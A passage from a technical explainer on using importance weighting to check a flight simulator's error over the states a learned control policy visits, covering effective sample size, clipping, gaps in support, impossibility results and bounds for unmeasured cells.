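which equals half the mean squared distance between w and the true ratio, up to a constant. It needs only an average over the live points and an average over the visits. Within one cell the expression is ½qw² − dw, which is smallest at w = d/q, as it should be. Another version, kernel mean matching, picks weights that make the reweighted live points agree with the visits on a large family of averages.

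Whatever the method, an analyst can check the weights by comparing a simple quantity, such as the share at a high angle of attack, between the weighted points and the policy's visits. In the example, points at a high angle carry 90 of the total weight of 170, or 53%, but 60% of the policy's visits are at a high angle. The shortfall comes from cell F, which the policy visits but which has no live points. If every visited cell had live points, a gap of that size would suggest poor weights.

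None of these methods corrects mistakes in the simulated visits themselves, such as the missing stalls in the earlier example.

### Weights for runs and weights for states

Much of the literature on importance weighting in reinforcement learning concerns a different ratio. Suppose an older policy μ produced a set of real runs, and an analyst wants to know how a new policy π would have performed. The probability of a run is the probability of its starting state times, at each step, the probability of the action and the probability of the next state. Both policies act in the same world, so when the analyst divides one run probability by the other, the starting state and the next-state probabilities cancel. What remains is

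W = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ).

This weight requires no model of the world, but it is a product of one ratio per step, so it can vary widely over many steps. If the squared ratio averages 1.2 at each step, independently of earlier steps, the average squared weight is about 6 after 10 steps and about 9,100 after 50.

A ratio of visited-state distributions avoids the product. It compares how often the new policy visits a state and action with how often the data contain them, regardless of the path that led there. DICE methods, named after "distribution correction estimation", estimate this ratio from recorded transitions. They use the fact that visits have to balance: a policy can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from somewhere else. In the discounted case, with shares that add up to 1,

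d(s′, a′) = π(a′ | s′) · [ (1 − γ) ρ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · d(s, a) ],

where ρ is the distribution of starting states and the sum runs over all states and actions. A DICE method replaces d with w · q, uses the recorded transitions in place of P, and searches for weights that satisfy the balance. It doesn't need to know the action probabilities of whoever collected the data.

Validation data from planned test points have no such action probabilities. A test card might specify holding 60 metres per second at 14 degrees and then moving a control surface by two degrees. No policy chose that action at random, and there is no run from take-off to landing, so the product of action ratios is undefined. The ratio of distributions still applies because it requires only the frequency of each state and action. Its denominator comes from the test plan or the flight record, and its numerator from simulator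 runs.

A DICE method could in principle estimate the numerator from real transitions, which would avoid the simulator's errors about which states the policy visits. But the recorded transitions would have to form the paths that the policy follows, and isolated test points rarely do. If analysts have complete flights of an older policy with known action probabilities, they can use the product instead for those flights, as Tangri and Calliess do.

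### When the same recorded state behaves differently

Hidden variables break the first assumption. Suppose the simulator's mean error in cell D is 0.05 in calm air and 0.30 in gusts, and the recorded state doesn't include wind. In D, the engineers flew 80% of their points in calm air, so the measured mean is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10. If half the policy's visits to D happen in gusts, the mean error over those visits is 0.175. The weighted error over the five cells should then be 0.095, but reweighting by cell still gives 0.080, however many live points there are.

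Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, describe this situation formally. Their real system contains a variable u that nobody records, and the simulator reproduces the average response over the values of u in the historical data:

simulated response to (x, a) = ∫ θ(x, a, u) ν_sim(du | x),

where θ is the true mean response and ν_sim the historical distribution of u. The real response is the same integral with the current distribution of u in place of ν_sim. If the distribution shifts, the same recorded state and action produce a different average outcome, although the mechanism θ hasn't changed. The simulator in this setting was exactly right for the period that supplied its data.

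They also show that a shift can be undetectable from the data. A shop that always orders the same amount and sells out can't tell whether a larger order would have sold too. Similarly, validation measurements from calm days can't show how the simulator's error changes in gusts, and nothing in the finished table indicates that the wind mattered.

Wind is a fairly mild case because the policy doesn't cause it. In combat, opponents adapt their tactics to what they face. If the live tests used a target drone flying a fixed pattern, the same recorded positions and speeds could lead to a different outcome against a real opponent. The aircraft's recent history can also matter. A test pilot may enter cell D gradually and let the airflow settle, but a policy that enters it by pulling up sharply arrives with the flow still disturbed. In both cases the hidden variable depends on the policy, so retraining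 the policy can change the error function as well as the weights.

If the engineers recorded the wind, they can split cell D into calm and gusty parts and reweight each. The first assumption then holds, but the other two become harder to meet. Splitting cell E by wind would leave its four points to cover two cells that together receive a quarter of the policy's visits.

### Calibrating a simulator for the states that matter

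The weights used to judge a simulator can also help to set its adjustable parameters, as Kisamori, Kanagawa and Yamazaki (2020) show in *Simulator Calibration under Covariate Shift with Kernels*. Their example is a factory in which one machine assembles products from three parts and another inspects them four at a time. The input x is the number of products required in a day, and the output is the total time needed to make them. The simulator's four parameters are the mean and variance of the processing time at each machine.

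Most of the data come from a trial period with orders below 110 products a day, but the factory will mainly have to fill larger orders. Above 110, workers and machines are overloaded and the total time rises sharply. The simulator does not model overload, so no setting of its four parameters fits both ranges. Ordinary calibration fits most of the data but predicts badly above 110.

Kisamori and colleagues instead look for parameters θ that give a small weighted squared error,

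(1/n) Σᵢ β(Xᵢ) · (Yᵢ − r(Xᵢ, θ))²,

where Yᵢ is the measured time, r(Xᵢ, θ) is the simulated one, and β is the importance weight. The simulator contains too many branching rules for calculus to find the minimum, so the method needs only forward runs:

1. Draw many candidate parameter settings from a prior distribution.
2. Run the simulator with each setting at the inputs where real data exist.
3. Compare each set of simulated outputs with the real ones, using a similarity measure that shrinks as the weighted squared error grows.
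4. Turn the similarities into an estimated distribution over parameters, and sample from it.
5. Run the simulator with the sampled parameters at new inputs to get a range of predictions.

With the weights, the calibrated simulator fits well when the input is above 110. This improvement is possible only because the trial period included some large orders. Kisamori and colleagues also mention climate prediction as an example of covariate shift, with data from the past and predictions for the future. If time is the input, as in their description, the weight is undefined at every future date because q is zero there.

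Whether calibration needs weights depends on the simulator. Gogolashvili and colleagues found that a flexible regression method converges to the truth with or without weights if the model can represent the true relation; otherwise, the weights determine which approximation it converges to. A flight simulator that models lift as a linear function of the angle of attack can't represent the true relation once the airflow separates. Weighting calibration toward high angles would improve the fit there and probably worsen it at low angles.

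The points used for calibration can't also serve as validation data under the defence rules mentioned at the start. A recalibrated simulator will predict somewhat different visits, so analysts have to recompute the weights. A newly trained policy may need another calibration.

### How many live points are enough?

For n independent live points, the variance of the weighted average is

(1/n) · ( E_q[w² ε²] − (E_q[w ε])² ).

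The variance of the estimate depends on the squared weights, so a few large weights can dominate it. Errors in the running example can't exceed 1, so the variance is at most E_q[w²]/n. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri show in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* that E_q[w²], the second moment of the weights, largely determines how reliable the method is.

If the weights have a maximum M, a standard inequality limits the gap between the weighted average and its true value, at 95% confidence, to M·√(ln 40 / 2n). With M = 12.5 and n = 200, the limit is 1.20, which is useless for an error between 0 and 1. A bound that uses the second moment is tighter. With 95% confidence, the true value exceeds the estimate by at most

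2M ln 20 / (3n) + √( 2 E_q[w²] ln 20 / n ).

The second moment in the example is 3.9, so the margin is 0.47 and the average error over the five covered cells could still be as high as 0.55. If every weight were 1, the margin would be 0.18.

Weights are often unbounded when states are continuous. Cortes and colleagues prove that a guarantee is still possible if the second moment of the weights is finite. For two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, this holds if the ratio of the data's standard deviation to the target's is more than about 0.71. If the policy's speeds have a standard deviation of 10 metres per second and the test speeds have one of 5 around the same mean, the ratio is 0.5 and the variance of the weights is infinite. This happens even though both distributions give positive probability to every speed, which satisfies the support assumption. In one of Cortes and colleagues'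 classification experiments, learning succeeded fairly quickly at a ratio of 0.75, but at 0.3 the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training points.

The usual summary of how uneven the weights are is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals n if all the weights are equal and approaches 1 if a single point has nearly all the weight. In the running example it is 170²/778, or about 37 for 200 points. The four points in cell E have 50 of the total weight of 170, or 29%.

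Even an effective sample size of 37 is too optimistic, because the formula ignores the errors themselves. Suppose the standard deviation of the measured errors in each cell equals their mean. The standard error is then 0.0032 for the plain average and 0.026 for the weighted average, about eight times as large. From the effective sample size alone, we would expect weighting to roughly double the standard error. The increase is larger because the errors vary most in cell E, where the weights are largest.

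A diagnostic can also look good because the important points are missing. If the engineers had drawn only 50 points in the same proportions, there would be a 36% chance that none came from cell E. In that case, an analyst who took the weights from the test plan would get a weighted error of about 0.03 and an effective sample size of about 24 of 50, or 48%, compared with 19% in the full example. The estimate would look more reliable even though its largest term was missing. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a related warning about judging convergence from the variance of the sample itself.

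Their main result is about how many points importance weighting needs. They measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the weight over the policy's visits:

L = E_d[ln w(x)].

A sample of roughly e^L points is provably both necessary and sufficient, provided that the logarithm of the weight stays fairly close to its average. With far fewer points, reweighting tends to fail even at estimating the average of a constant, because the weights in the sample add up to too little. Normalizing the weights doesn't reduce the number of points needed.

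For the five covered cells alone, with their visits rescaled to sum to 1, L is 0.84, e^L is about 2.3, and the second moment is 5.4. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that e^L can never exceed the second moment and that the gap between them can be arbitrarily large. These figures are small because the example has only a few cells. But divergences add across independent variables, so each further variable with the same mismatch multiplies e^L by 2.3 and the second moment by 5.4. With ten such variables, e^L is about 4,600 and the second moment about 20 million. The requirement based on the variance is therefore often far too strict, but both requirements grow exponentially with the number of mismatched variables.

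The worst-case error of every estimator grows with the mismatch between the two distributions, as Metelli, Russo and Restelli prove in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*. Their proof uses a system with two states, one of them rare in the data. A sample that happens to contain only the common state looks the same whatever the value in the rare state, so no method can recover that value from it.

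Reinforcement learning theory usually summarises the mismatch with a concentrability coefficient. In its simplest form, this is the largest weight on any visited state and action, like the constant κ that Dann and colleagues use. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as a multiplier on the amount of data needed that stays large no matter how simple the system is. If the coefficient is infinite, as it is in the running example because of cell F, no amount of data guarantees an improved policy without further assumptions.

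### Clipping and self-normalization

Analysts often clip the weights, replacing any weight above a threshold with the threshold itself. With a threshold of 5, the points in cell E lose more than half their weight. The effective sample size rises from 37 to 77, and the standard error falls from 0.026 to 0.011. But the weighted error also falls, from 0.080 to 0.050.

This bias is dangerous in validation because it always makes the simulator look better. Simulator errors are never negative, so lowering a weight can only lower the total. In the example, the bias of 0.030 is larger than the reduction in standard error, so clipping makes the estimate less accurate. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that a well-chosen threshold can make weighted regression converge faster, but Cortes and colleagues warn that clipping doesn't always improve results. Anyone who clips should report the threshold, the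 share of points it affects and the unclipped result.

Self-normalization divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

Σᵢ wᵢ eᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ = 16/170 = 0.094.

Dividing by the sum of the weights gives an estimate that can't exceed the largest measured error, and it requires knowing the weights only up to a common factor. The estimate is biased in finite samples because the weights also appear in the denominator, but the bias disappears as the sample grows if the support assumption holds. In the example, 0.080 and 0.094 differ because of cell F. The weights average 0.85 instead of 1, and dividing by their sum assumes F's error equals the average over the policy's visits to the other five cells.

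Metelli and colleagues propose a smoother alternative to clipping. They replace each weight with a generalized mean of that weight and 1, which pulls it towards 1. In one version, a setting of 0.1 reduces a weight of 12.5 to 5.8 and barely changes a weight of 0.17. Like clipping, this adds some bias but makes the estimates steadier.

Smoothing the weights doesn't add any data. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried to predict how well language models would answer 4,961 prompts by reweighting another model's recorded answers. Their smoothing raised the effective sample size from below 1% to above 80%, but the resulting estimates ranked only 47% of pairs of models correctly, about as well as guessing. The recorded answers rarely resembled those that the other models would typically give. They derive a floor for the standard error that no reweighting of this kind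 can beat. Leaving out a factor for mismatch within the region, which is at least 1, the floor is

σ · α / √(β n),

where α is the target's share of visits to some region, β the data's share, and σ the smallest standard deviation of the outcome there. For cell E, α is 0.25, β is 0.02 and n is 200. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the floor is 0.025, which is nearly all of the standard error of 0.026 calculated above.

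### How small effective samples get in practice

Medical researchers often train treatment policies on hospital records and then have to evaluate them without trying them on patients. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, evaluated a policy that chooses fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. They limited each action ratio to between 1/20 and 20, which affected 47% of the ratios, and then multiplied the ratios along each patient's stay. The effective sample size was 1.9 of 500 patients, and a single patient carried two thirds of the weight.

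Pei and colleagues also trained a separate policy only to imitate the clinicians. Its effective sample size was also small, at 2.46, so departing from normal care doesn't fully explain the problem. They explain that small differences from the clinicians' estimated behaviour add up over a stay. They also cite *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* (Lee, Chung and colleagues, 2024), a study of sedative dosing that had an effective sample size of 3.33 in 2,531 intensive-care admissions.

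The effective sample size can also be very small when runs are short. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, with only two decisions per patient. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the sample under one definition of success and 2.5% under another, and the largest weight reached 9.8 × 10¹⁴. Doctors had prescribed an anticoagulant without a statin in only 2.5% of cases, but the learned policy recommended anticoagulants much more often. Rhee required an effective sample size of at least 10% of the sample, and so rejected importance weighting for this evaluation.

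| Evaluation | Sample | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, sedative dosing | 2,531 admissions | 0.13% |
| Rhee, stroke, first definition of success | 44,894 patients | 0.21% |
| Rhee, stroke, second definition of success | 44,894 patients | 2.5% |
| Pei and colleagues, sepsis, selected policy | 500 patients | 0.4% |
| Pei and colleagues, sepsis, imitation policy | 500 patients | 0.5% |
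| Running example | 200 live points | 19% |

The medical figures are for weights on whole runs, so a ratio of visited-state distributions for the same policies could be less extreme. The running example has only a few cells, and the figure for a real aircraft with many state variables would probably be well below 19%.

At a second hospital, Pei and colleagues kept the effective sample size above 97 in each of three groups of about 190 patients. They did this partly by blending each policy with the clinicians' estimated behaviour until the ratios were small enough, so the evaluation applied to the blended policies and not the original ones. They also reduced the number of treatment options from 25 to 5.

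Unlike these researchers, flight-test engineers can choose where to measure next. Adding 46 live points in cell E, bringing that cell to 50, would raise the effective sample size from 37 of 200 to about 142 of 246, whereas adding them in cell A would leave it at 37.

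## Why does reweighting fail where there are no validation data?

More live points in cell E would make the weighted error more precise, but they would give no information about cell F. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives a medical example of the same problem. If a data set contains no women, no choice of weights on the men can correct for the absence of women.

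### The missing term

The argument has three premises:

1. The quantity of interest is the simulator's average error over all of the policy's visits, including visits to states that nobody has measured.
2. The weighted estimate is a sum over live points, and each term is a weight times a measured error.
3. A state without live points has no measured error to multiply, so it adds nothing to the sum, whatever its weight would have been.

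To see what the estimate leaves out, split the true average according to whether the live tests could have reached each state:

E_d[ε] = Σ d(x)·ε(x) over states with q(x) > 0, plus Σ d(x)·ε(x) over states with q(x) = 0.

With enough live points, the weighted estimate settles on the first sum. The second sum is missing, and it equals

(share of visits outside the support) × (mean error over those visits).

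In the running example the missing term is 0.15 times the error in cell F, so the true average is 0.080 + 0.15·ε(F).

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves the equivalent result for systems that choose actions, such as which film to recommend. Using an old policy's records to evaluate a new one gives a bias of minus the expected reward on actions the old policy never took. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a classifier's weighted error is always below its true error if the test data extend beyond the support of the training data. The proof requires a loss that is always positive, but a simulator's error can be zero, so here the weighted error is at most the true error.

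More data of the same kind don't help. With 200 million live points in the same proportions, the standard error would fall from 0.026 to 0.000026. The analyst would report 0.080 with great confidence, but the true average could still be as high as 0.230. Clipping and smoothing don't help either, because they reduce variance and the problem is bias.

Leaving a term out is the same as setting it to zero, which is the best possible value for an error. Suppose the engineers had reweighted accuracy (one minus the error) instead. The weighted accuracy would be 0.85 − 0.080 = 0.77, which implies an error of 0.230. With the same measurements and weights, this version treats the simulator as always wrong in cell F. Sachdeva and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained policies on records with unsupported actions. Moving the rewards from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0 made ordinary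 importance weighting do much worse, because missing rewards count as zero, which had changed from the worst possible value to the best.

The bias also distorts comparisons between policies. A policy that flew only in cell F would have a weighted error of zero. Training tends to push policies towards unmeasured states, so an authority that ranked policies by weighted error could favour the ones it knew least about. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, in which a good policy has an average reward of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy chooses actions missing from the records at least 60% of the time, importance weighting can select it over the good one even with unlimited data.

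### Two worlds with the same data

A cleverer estimator can't recover the missing term. Imagine two worlds that differ only in how the real aircraft behaves in cell F:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in cells A to E | as measured | as measured |
| Error in cell F | 0 | 1 |
| True average error | 0.080 | 0.230 |

No live point comes from cell F, so the flight tests produce the same 200 measurements in both worlds. An estimator computes its answer from the data, so it must give the same answer in both. The true values in the two worlds, 0.080 and 0.230, are 0.150 apart, so any single answer is wrong by at least 0.075 in one of them. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is 0.155, which is wrong by 0.075 in either world. An estimator that uses random numbers does no better, because its answers have the same distribution in both worlds.

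The proof assumes that both worlds are possible. Engineers who knew how quickly the error can change between neighbouring cells might be able to rule one out. Without that knowledge, they can still report a range instead of a single number, as *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) does for treatment effects.

The proof also assumes that a fraction 0.15 of the policy's visits are to cell F in both worlds. That holds for simulated visits, because both worlds have the same simulator. Real visits might differ, since an aircraft that behaves differently in cell F will go on to different states. The proof doesn't depend on a small sample, noisy measurements, poor weights or hidden variables.

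Two such worlds can both be plausible. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example in which two simple rules fit the data perfectly and disagree about every new case. Similarly, suppose a flight-test campaign covered only slow flight at a high angle of attack and fast flight at a low angle, and the simulator was wrong in every slow test and right in every fast one. The data fit two explanations equally well. If the high angle caused the errors, the simulator will also be wrong in fast flight at a high angle, but if the low speed caused them, it will be right there.

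*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026), a theoretical paper on multi-step reasoning, proves a more general version. If a policy never takes a certain action in certain situations, two models can produce identical data but imply different effects for that action there. The paper's two remedies are to assume a link between the unsupported cases and the supported ones, or to collect new data from the unsupported cases.

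An experiment by Fang and colleagues illustrates the second remedy. They trained classifiers to separate red points from blue ones in a grid of four squares, with training data from only the two squares on the left. Importance weighting worked well in one version of the task and failed completely in the other, although both versions lacked training data from the same two squares. Their own method worked in both versions, but it used four extra labelled points, one from each square.

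### What the impossibility theorems say

In machine learning, domain adaptation means learning from one distribution, the source, to make predictions in another, the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider a learner that has labelled examples from the source and unlabelled ones from the target. An analyst validating a simulator is in the same position, with measured errors for the live points but not for the states the policy visits.

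They examine three conditions:

- **Covariate shift:** the same input has the same distribution of labels in the source and the target.
- **Similar distributions:** the source and target give nearly the same probability to every region of a certain kind, such as every interval.
- **A shared rule:** some rule in the learner's repertoire predicts well in both.

Assuming covariate shift along with either similar distributions or a shared rule isn't enough to guarantee success. In both cases, for any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling makes the learner wrong on at least half of the target with probability at least one half. Similar distributions and a shared rule are enough together, even without covariate shift.

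The proof for similar distributions also uses two worlds. The source consists of the odd multiples of some small step and the target of the even multiples. Every interval contains nearly the same share of both, but they have no point in common. Two labellings can then agree on every source point and disagree on every target point. For example, the engineers might have tested only at 41, 43 and 45 metres per second while the policy flew only at 42, 44 and 46. A count by speed class would show full coverage even though the engineers tested none of the speeds the policy uses.

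This would matter in practice only if the simulator's error jumped between 0 and 1 with each small change in speed, which is physically implausible over most of the envelope. Nearby measurements can therefore still be useful, but the theorem shows that their value depends on an assumption about how smoothly the error varies, which the measurements alone can't guarantee. Kouw and Loog (2019) similarly conclude in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* that every domain adaptation method relies on some condition its user has to assume, so every method fails on some problem.

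### Why the failure is silent

The usual outputs of a reweighting analysis do not show that a term is missing. An analyst can present the self-normalized estimate of 0.094 as the average error over the covered visits only. But *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on evaluating policies from logged data, notes that common remedies of this kind change the population being studied. The restricted estimate is therefore of little use to someone who wants to know about the visits left out.

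If retraining changed the policy so that 90% of its visits were to cell F and the rest were divided among the other cells in the same proportions as before, every weight would shrink by the same factor, so the self-normalized estimate would still be 0.094 and the effective sample size 37. The ordinary weighted estimate would fall from 0.080 to 0.009, so the simulator would seem to have improved. The true average could be anything from 0.009 to 0.909.

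The software wouldn't raise an error either. The true weight in cell F is 0.15 divided by zero, but the analysis uses weights only at live points, and none of those are in F. Even if someone evaluated a fitted density ratio there, a smooth model would return an ordinary finite number. Fang and colleagues add that standard two-sample tests can't reveal a gap in support, because they respond to any difference between the distributions, and these two already differ.

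The effective sample size can even improve when overlap disappears. *Mandoline* (2021), which presents a method for evaluating models on new data, describes how this happens when the weights come from logistic regression. If a few source points fall inside the target's support, they get very large weights and the effective sample size drops. If none do, suitable regularization, which penalizes extreme fits, keeps all the weights moderate, so the effective sample size is higher. An analyst who looked only at the effective sample size might therefore prefer the data set with no overlap.

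### The average weight as a warning sign

One simple check does respond to the missing visits. If the live data support every visited state, the true weights average 1 over the live data, because

E_q[w] = Σ q(x) · d(x)/q(x) = Σ d(x), over states with q(x) > 0,

and the shares of visits add up to 1. If some visits fall outside the support, the sum stops short by exactly their share. In the running example the weights average 0.85, so 0.15 of the visits are missing. Sachdeva and colleagues prove this relation for recorded actions. In their experiments, the average weight plus the unsupported share converged to 1 as the data grew.

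The check can also reveal states that the tests missed by chance. In the earlier case of 50 live points with none in cell E, the effective sample size looked better than in the full example, but the average weight would have been about 0.61, which is a clear warning.

However, the average weight is noisy under random sampling. If the 200 live points were random draws and the analyst knew the true weights, the standard error of the average would be about 0.13, nearly as large as the shortfall of 0.15. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 1,270 points. The noise disappears if the weights come from the actual counts in each cell, but then the analyst can already see the empty cell in the table.

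Estimated weights often hide the shortfall, because many fitting methods make the weights average 1 by design. KLIEP, a widely used method described in *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026), chooses the weight function r that maximises the average of log r over the visits while keeping the average of r over the live points at exactly 1. In the running example, KLIEP with a separate weight for each covered cell would make every weight too large by a factor of 1/0.85, or about 1.18. The weighted error would then be 0.094, the same as after self-normalization. The neural networks in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) are also trained towards an average of 1, along with other constraints. Even the squared-error fit described earlier gives an average of exactly 1 if the model has a constant term and is fitted without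 regularization.

An overly smooth model can also hide the gap. If it didn't distinguish cell E from cell F, it would count the visits to both cells toward E's four live points. Their weight would rise from 12.5 to 20, the average weight would be 1, and the weighted error would be 0.110.

Each of these calculations amounts to a different guess about cell F:

| Calculation | Average weight | Estimated error | Error it implies in cell F |
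|---|---|---|---|
| True weights, applied to errors | 0.85 | 0.080 | 0 |
| Weights that must average 1 | 1 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| One weight for cells E and F | 1 | 0.110 | 0.20 |
| True weights, applied to accuracy | 0.85 | 0.230 | 1 |

The two calculations that give a reassuring average weight also rely on guesses, and an analyst can't tell from the live data which of the four calculations is closest to the truth. The analyst should therefore compute the average weight before any normalization and also check directly which visits have no live points nearby.

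### Thin support and no support

A state has thin support if the live tests could reach it but rarely do. The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) separates this case from a complete lack of support. With thin support the weights exist, so reweighting works given enough data.

With a finite data set, it can make no practical difference whether the support assumption holds. Suppose each live point had a one-in-a-million chance of landing in cell F. The assumption would then hold, and the weighted estimate would be unbiased. But 200 points would miss the cell 99.98% of the time, and the estimate would still be about 0.080. In the remaining 0.02% of cases, a single point with a weight of 150,000 would add 750 times its measured error to the estimate. The estimate is right on average only because these rare, enormous overestimates offset the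 usual underestimate. Ben-David and colleagues similarly note that giving the unsupported points in their examples a tiny probability instead of zero wouldn't change the results.

Only the test plan can show which case applies. If 200 random draws include none from cell F, the cell's share could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, not far below cell E's 2%.

Validation data are less likely to cover all the states a policy visits as the number of variables grows. With ten independent variables, a policy that stays within the tested range of each one 90% of the time stays within all ten ranges only 35% of the time. With enough variables, even two samples from the same region may have no state in common.

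*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that a learner without labelled target data can need many samples even in a setting that seems very favourable, which is described in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020). No true weight exceeds 2, and the learner knows that every target point has the same label, so a single labelled target point would reveal that label. Without one, the learner has to find out which source points also belong to the target, and the number of samples it needs grows at least with the square root of the number of possible states. For the 10 million cells mentioned earlier, an error of at most 10% with 90% confidence requires at least 2,400 samples, including unlabelled ones, which a simulator can easily generate. But the same kind of limit holds for labels that vary smoothly, and it grows exponentially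 with the number of variables. If points with opposite labels must be at least a quarter of a variable's range apart, the minimum with 20 variables is about 7.6 million samples.

Reweighting can also fail because a policy is deterministic. Suppose a policy always moves a control surface by exactly 2 degrees in a certain state. Test pilots' movements vary continuously, so the probability that one is exactly 2 degrees is zero. Strictly speaking, none of the policy's state-action pairs has support, even if the pilots made hundreds of movements between 1.9 and 2.1 degrees. Engineers can group those movements into one cell, which is reasonable if the simulator's error hardly changes over that range, but the two-worlds proof makes no such assumption about the error.

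Gaps also matter more when the analyst weights whole runs. If 15% of visits fall in cell F and visits are independent, 80% of ten-step runs pass through it, and none of those runs could appear in the live data. The other 20% can still occur in both distributions of runs, so Chen and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that a gap at one step leaves the two distributions with no overlap.

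Johansson and colleagues handle both thin and absent support by setting a minimum density. Above the minimum, they use importance weights. Below it, they give measured errors a weight of 1 and add the largest possible error times the amount by which the share of visits exceeds the share of data. With a minimum of 0.01, only cell F falls below, and the upper limit on the average error is 0.080 + 0.15 = 0.230. With a minimum of 0.05, cell E also falls below. This makes the estimate steadier by reducing the largest weight from 12.5 to 2.5, but it raises the limit to 0.034 + 0.38 = 0.414.

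Predictions can still be accurate where there is no support. Johansson and colleagues discuss a standard benchmark in which a network learns from plain handwritten digits and is tested on digits laid over colour photographs. The plain digits give no support to the colour images. Networks trained only on the plain digits still classified more than 55% of the colour images correctly. Methods that also used unlabelled colour images exceeded 80%, compared with more than 95% for networks trained on labelled colour images. The networks trained without colour labels could do this because a digit's shape determines its label in both sets.

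## What can still be concluded about states with no validation data?

The two-worlds proof shows that the 200 live points alone can't determine the error in cell F. But engineers usually also know the largest possible error, and they may have reasons to think that the error changes gradually or that the same physics applies at every speed. Stronger assumptions narrow the range of possible errors further, but they are harder to check in a cell where nobody has flown.

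### Assuming only the range of the error

The running example measures error by total variation distance, which always lies between 0 and 1. The policy's average error therefore lies between 0.080 and 0.230, which are its values in the two worlds.

In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) use bounds of this kind, named after the economist Charles Manski, to evaluate a policy from another policy's records. They use importance weighting to estimate the contribution of the covered situations, then add the lowest and highest amounts that the uncovered situations could contribute.

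The width of the interval equals cell F's share of the visits. If only 1% of the policy's visits were to F, the interval would be 0.01 wide, and an authority might need no further assumption. Analysts should therefore calculate the uncovered share before trying a more elaborate method.

Total variation distance can never fall outside the assumed range. But an error in metres per second has no natural maximum, so engineers would have to choose one, and a single larger error would prove it wrong. The interval also depends on two estimates. The share of 0.15 comes from simulated visits and is too low if the real aircraft enters F more often than in simulation. The other estimate, 0.080, has a standard error of 0.026, and allowing two standard errors at each end widens the interval to about 0.03 to 0.28.

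A sharp cutoff between covered and uncovered states can also make the limits jump. If an analyst judged cell E's four live points too few and counted it as uncovered too, the upper limit would rise from 0.230 to 0.430. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* replaces non-smooth bounds with smooth approximations that always contain them. Less smoothing gives tighter bounds but noisier estimates.

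### Assuming the error changes gradually

Suppose the simulator's error changes by at most 0.25 between adjacent cells. Cell C has an error of 0.03, so the error in F is at most 0.28. The limit based on cell E is 0.45, which is looser and so doesn't change the result. The policy's average error then lies between 0.080 and 0.080 + 0.15 × 0.28 = 0.122.

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz assumption. In general, it limits the error at an uncovered state x to

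ε(x) ≤ min over covered x′ of [ ε(x′) + L · distance(x, x′) ],

where L is the largest change allowed per unit of distance. Khan and colleagues prove that, when this is the only assumption, checking each uncovered state against the covered ones gives the tightest possible bounds. Uncovered states add no further limits on one another, because a route through a second uncovered state is never shorter than the direct one.

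| Largest change allowed between adjacent cells | Error in cell F | Policy's average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.02 to 0.21 | 0.083 to 0.112 |
| 0.25 | 0 to 0.28 | 0.080 to 0.122 |
| 0.50 | 0 to 0.53 | 0.080 to 0.160 |
| 0.97 or more | 0 to 1 | 0.080 to 0.230 |

Live points can show that L is too small. The measured error rises by 0.18 from cell B to cell E, which contradicts any smaller L, although E's average is uncertain because it comes from only four points. But no live point shows how much the error changes from a covered cell to F. F's error could be 0.90, which is 0.87 above C's, and the engineers' 200 measurements would be the same. Khan and colleagues likewise warn that the steepest change in the covered region gives only a lower limit on L.

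If the engineers had made this estimate before flying in cell E, they would have set L to 0.08, the largest change among cells A to D, and expected an error of at most 0.10 in E. The measured error is 0.20. Even 0.25 may be too low for F. At a high angle of attack, the error rises from 0.10 to 0.20 between slow and medium speed. Another rise of 0.10 would bring F to 0.30, which is 0.27 above cell C.

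Detecting that a constant is too small can take a lot of data. Khan and colleagues tested several values on an eight-variable yeast data set from which they had removed some of the overlap. With L = 2, the fitted outcome function met the assumption in every sample of 4,000 points but in only 11% of samples of 10,000. They used a regularized model, which may hide steep changes when there is little data, so a violation could easily go undetected with only 200 live points.

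They recommend starting from the required average error and working out how large L can be, rather than committing to one value of L. If the average error must be at most 0.15, the error in F must be at most 0.47, and L can be as high as 0.44. That is about 2.4 times the largest measured change, which leaves some margin. If the average error must be at most 0.10, L can be no higher than about 0.10, and the largest measured change already exceeds that.

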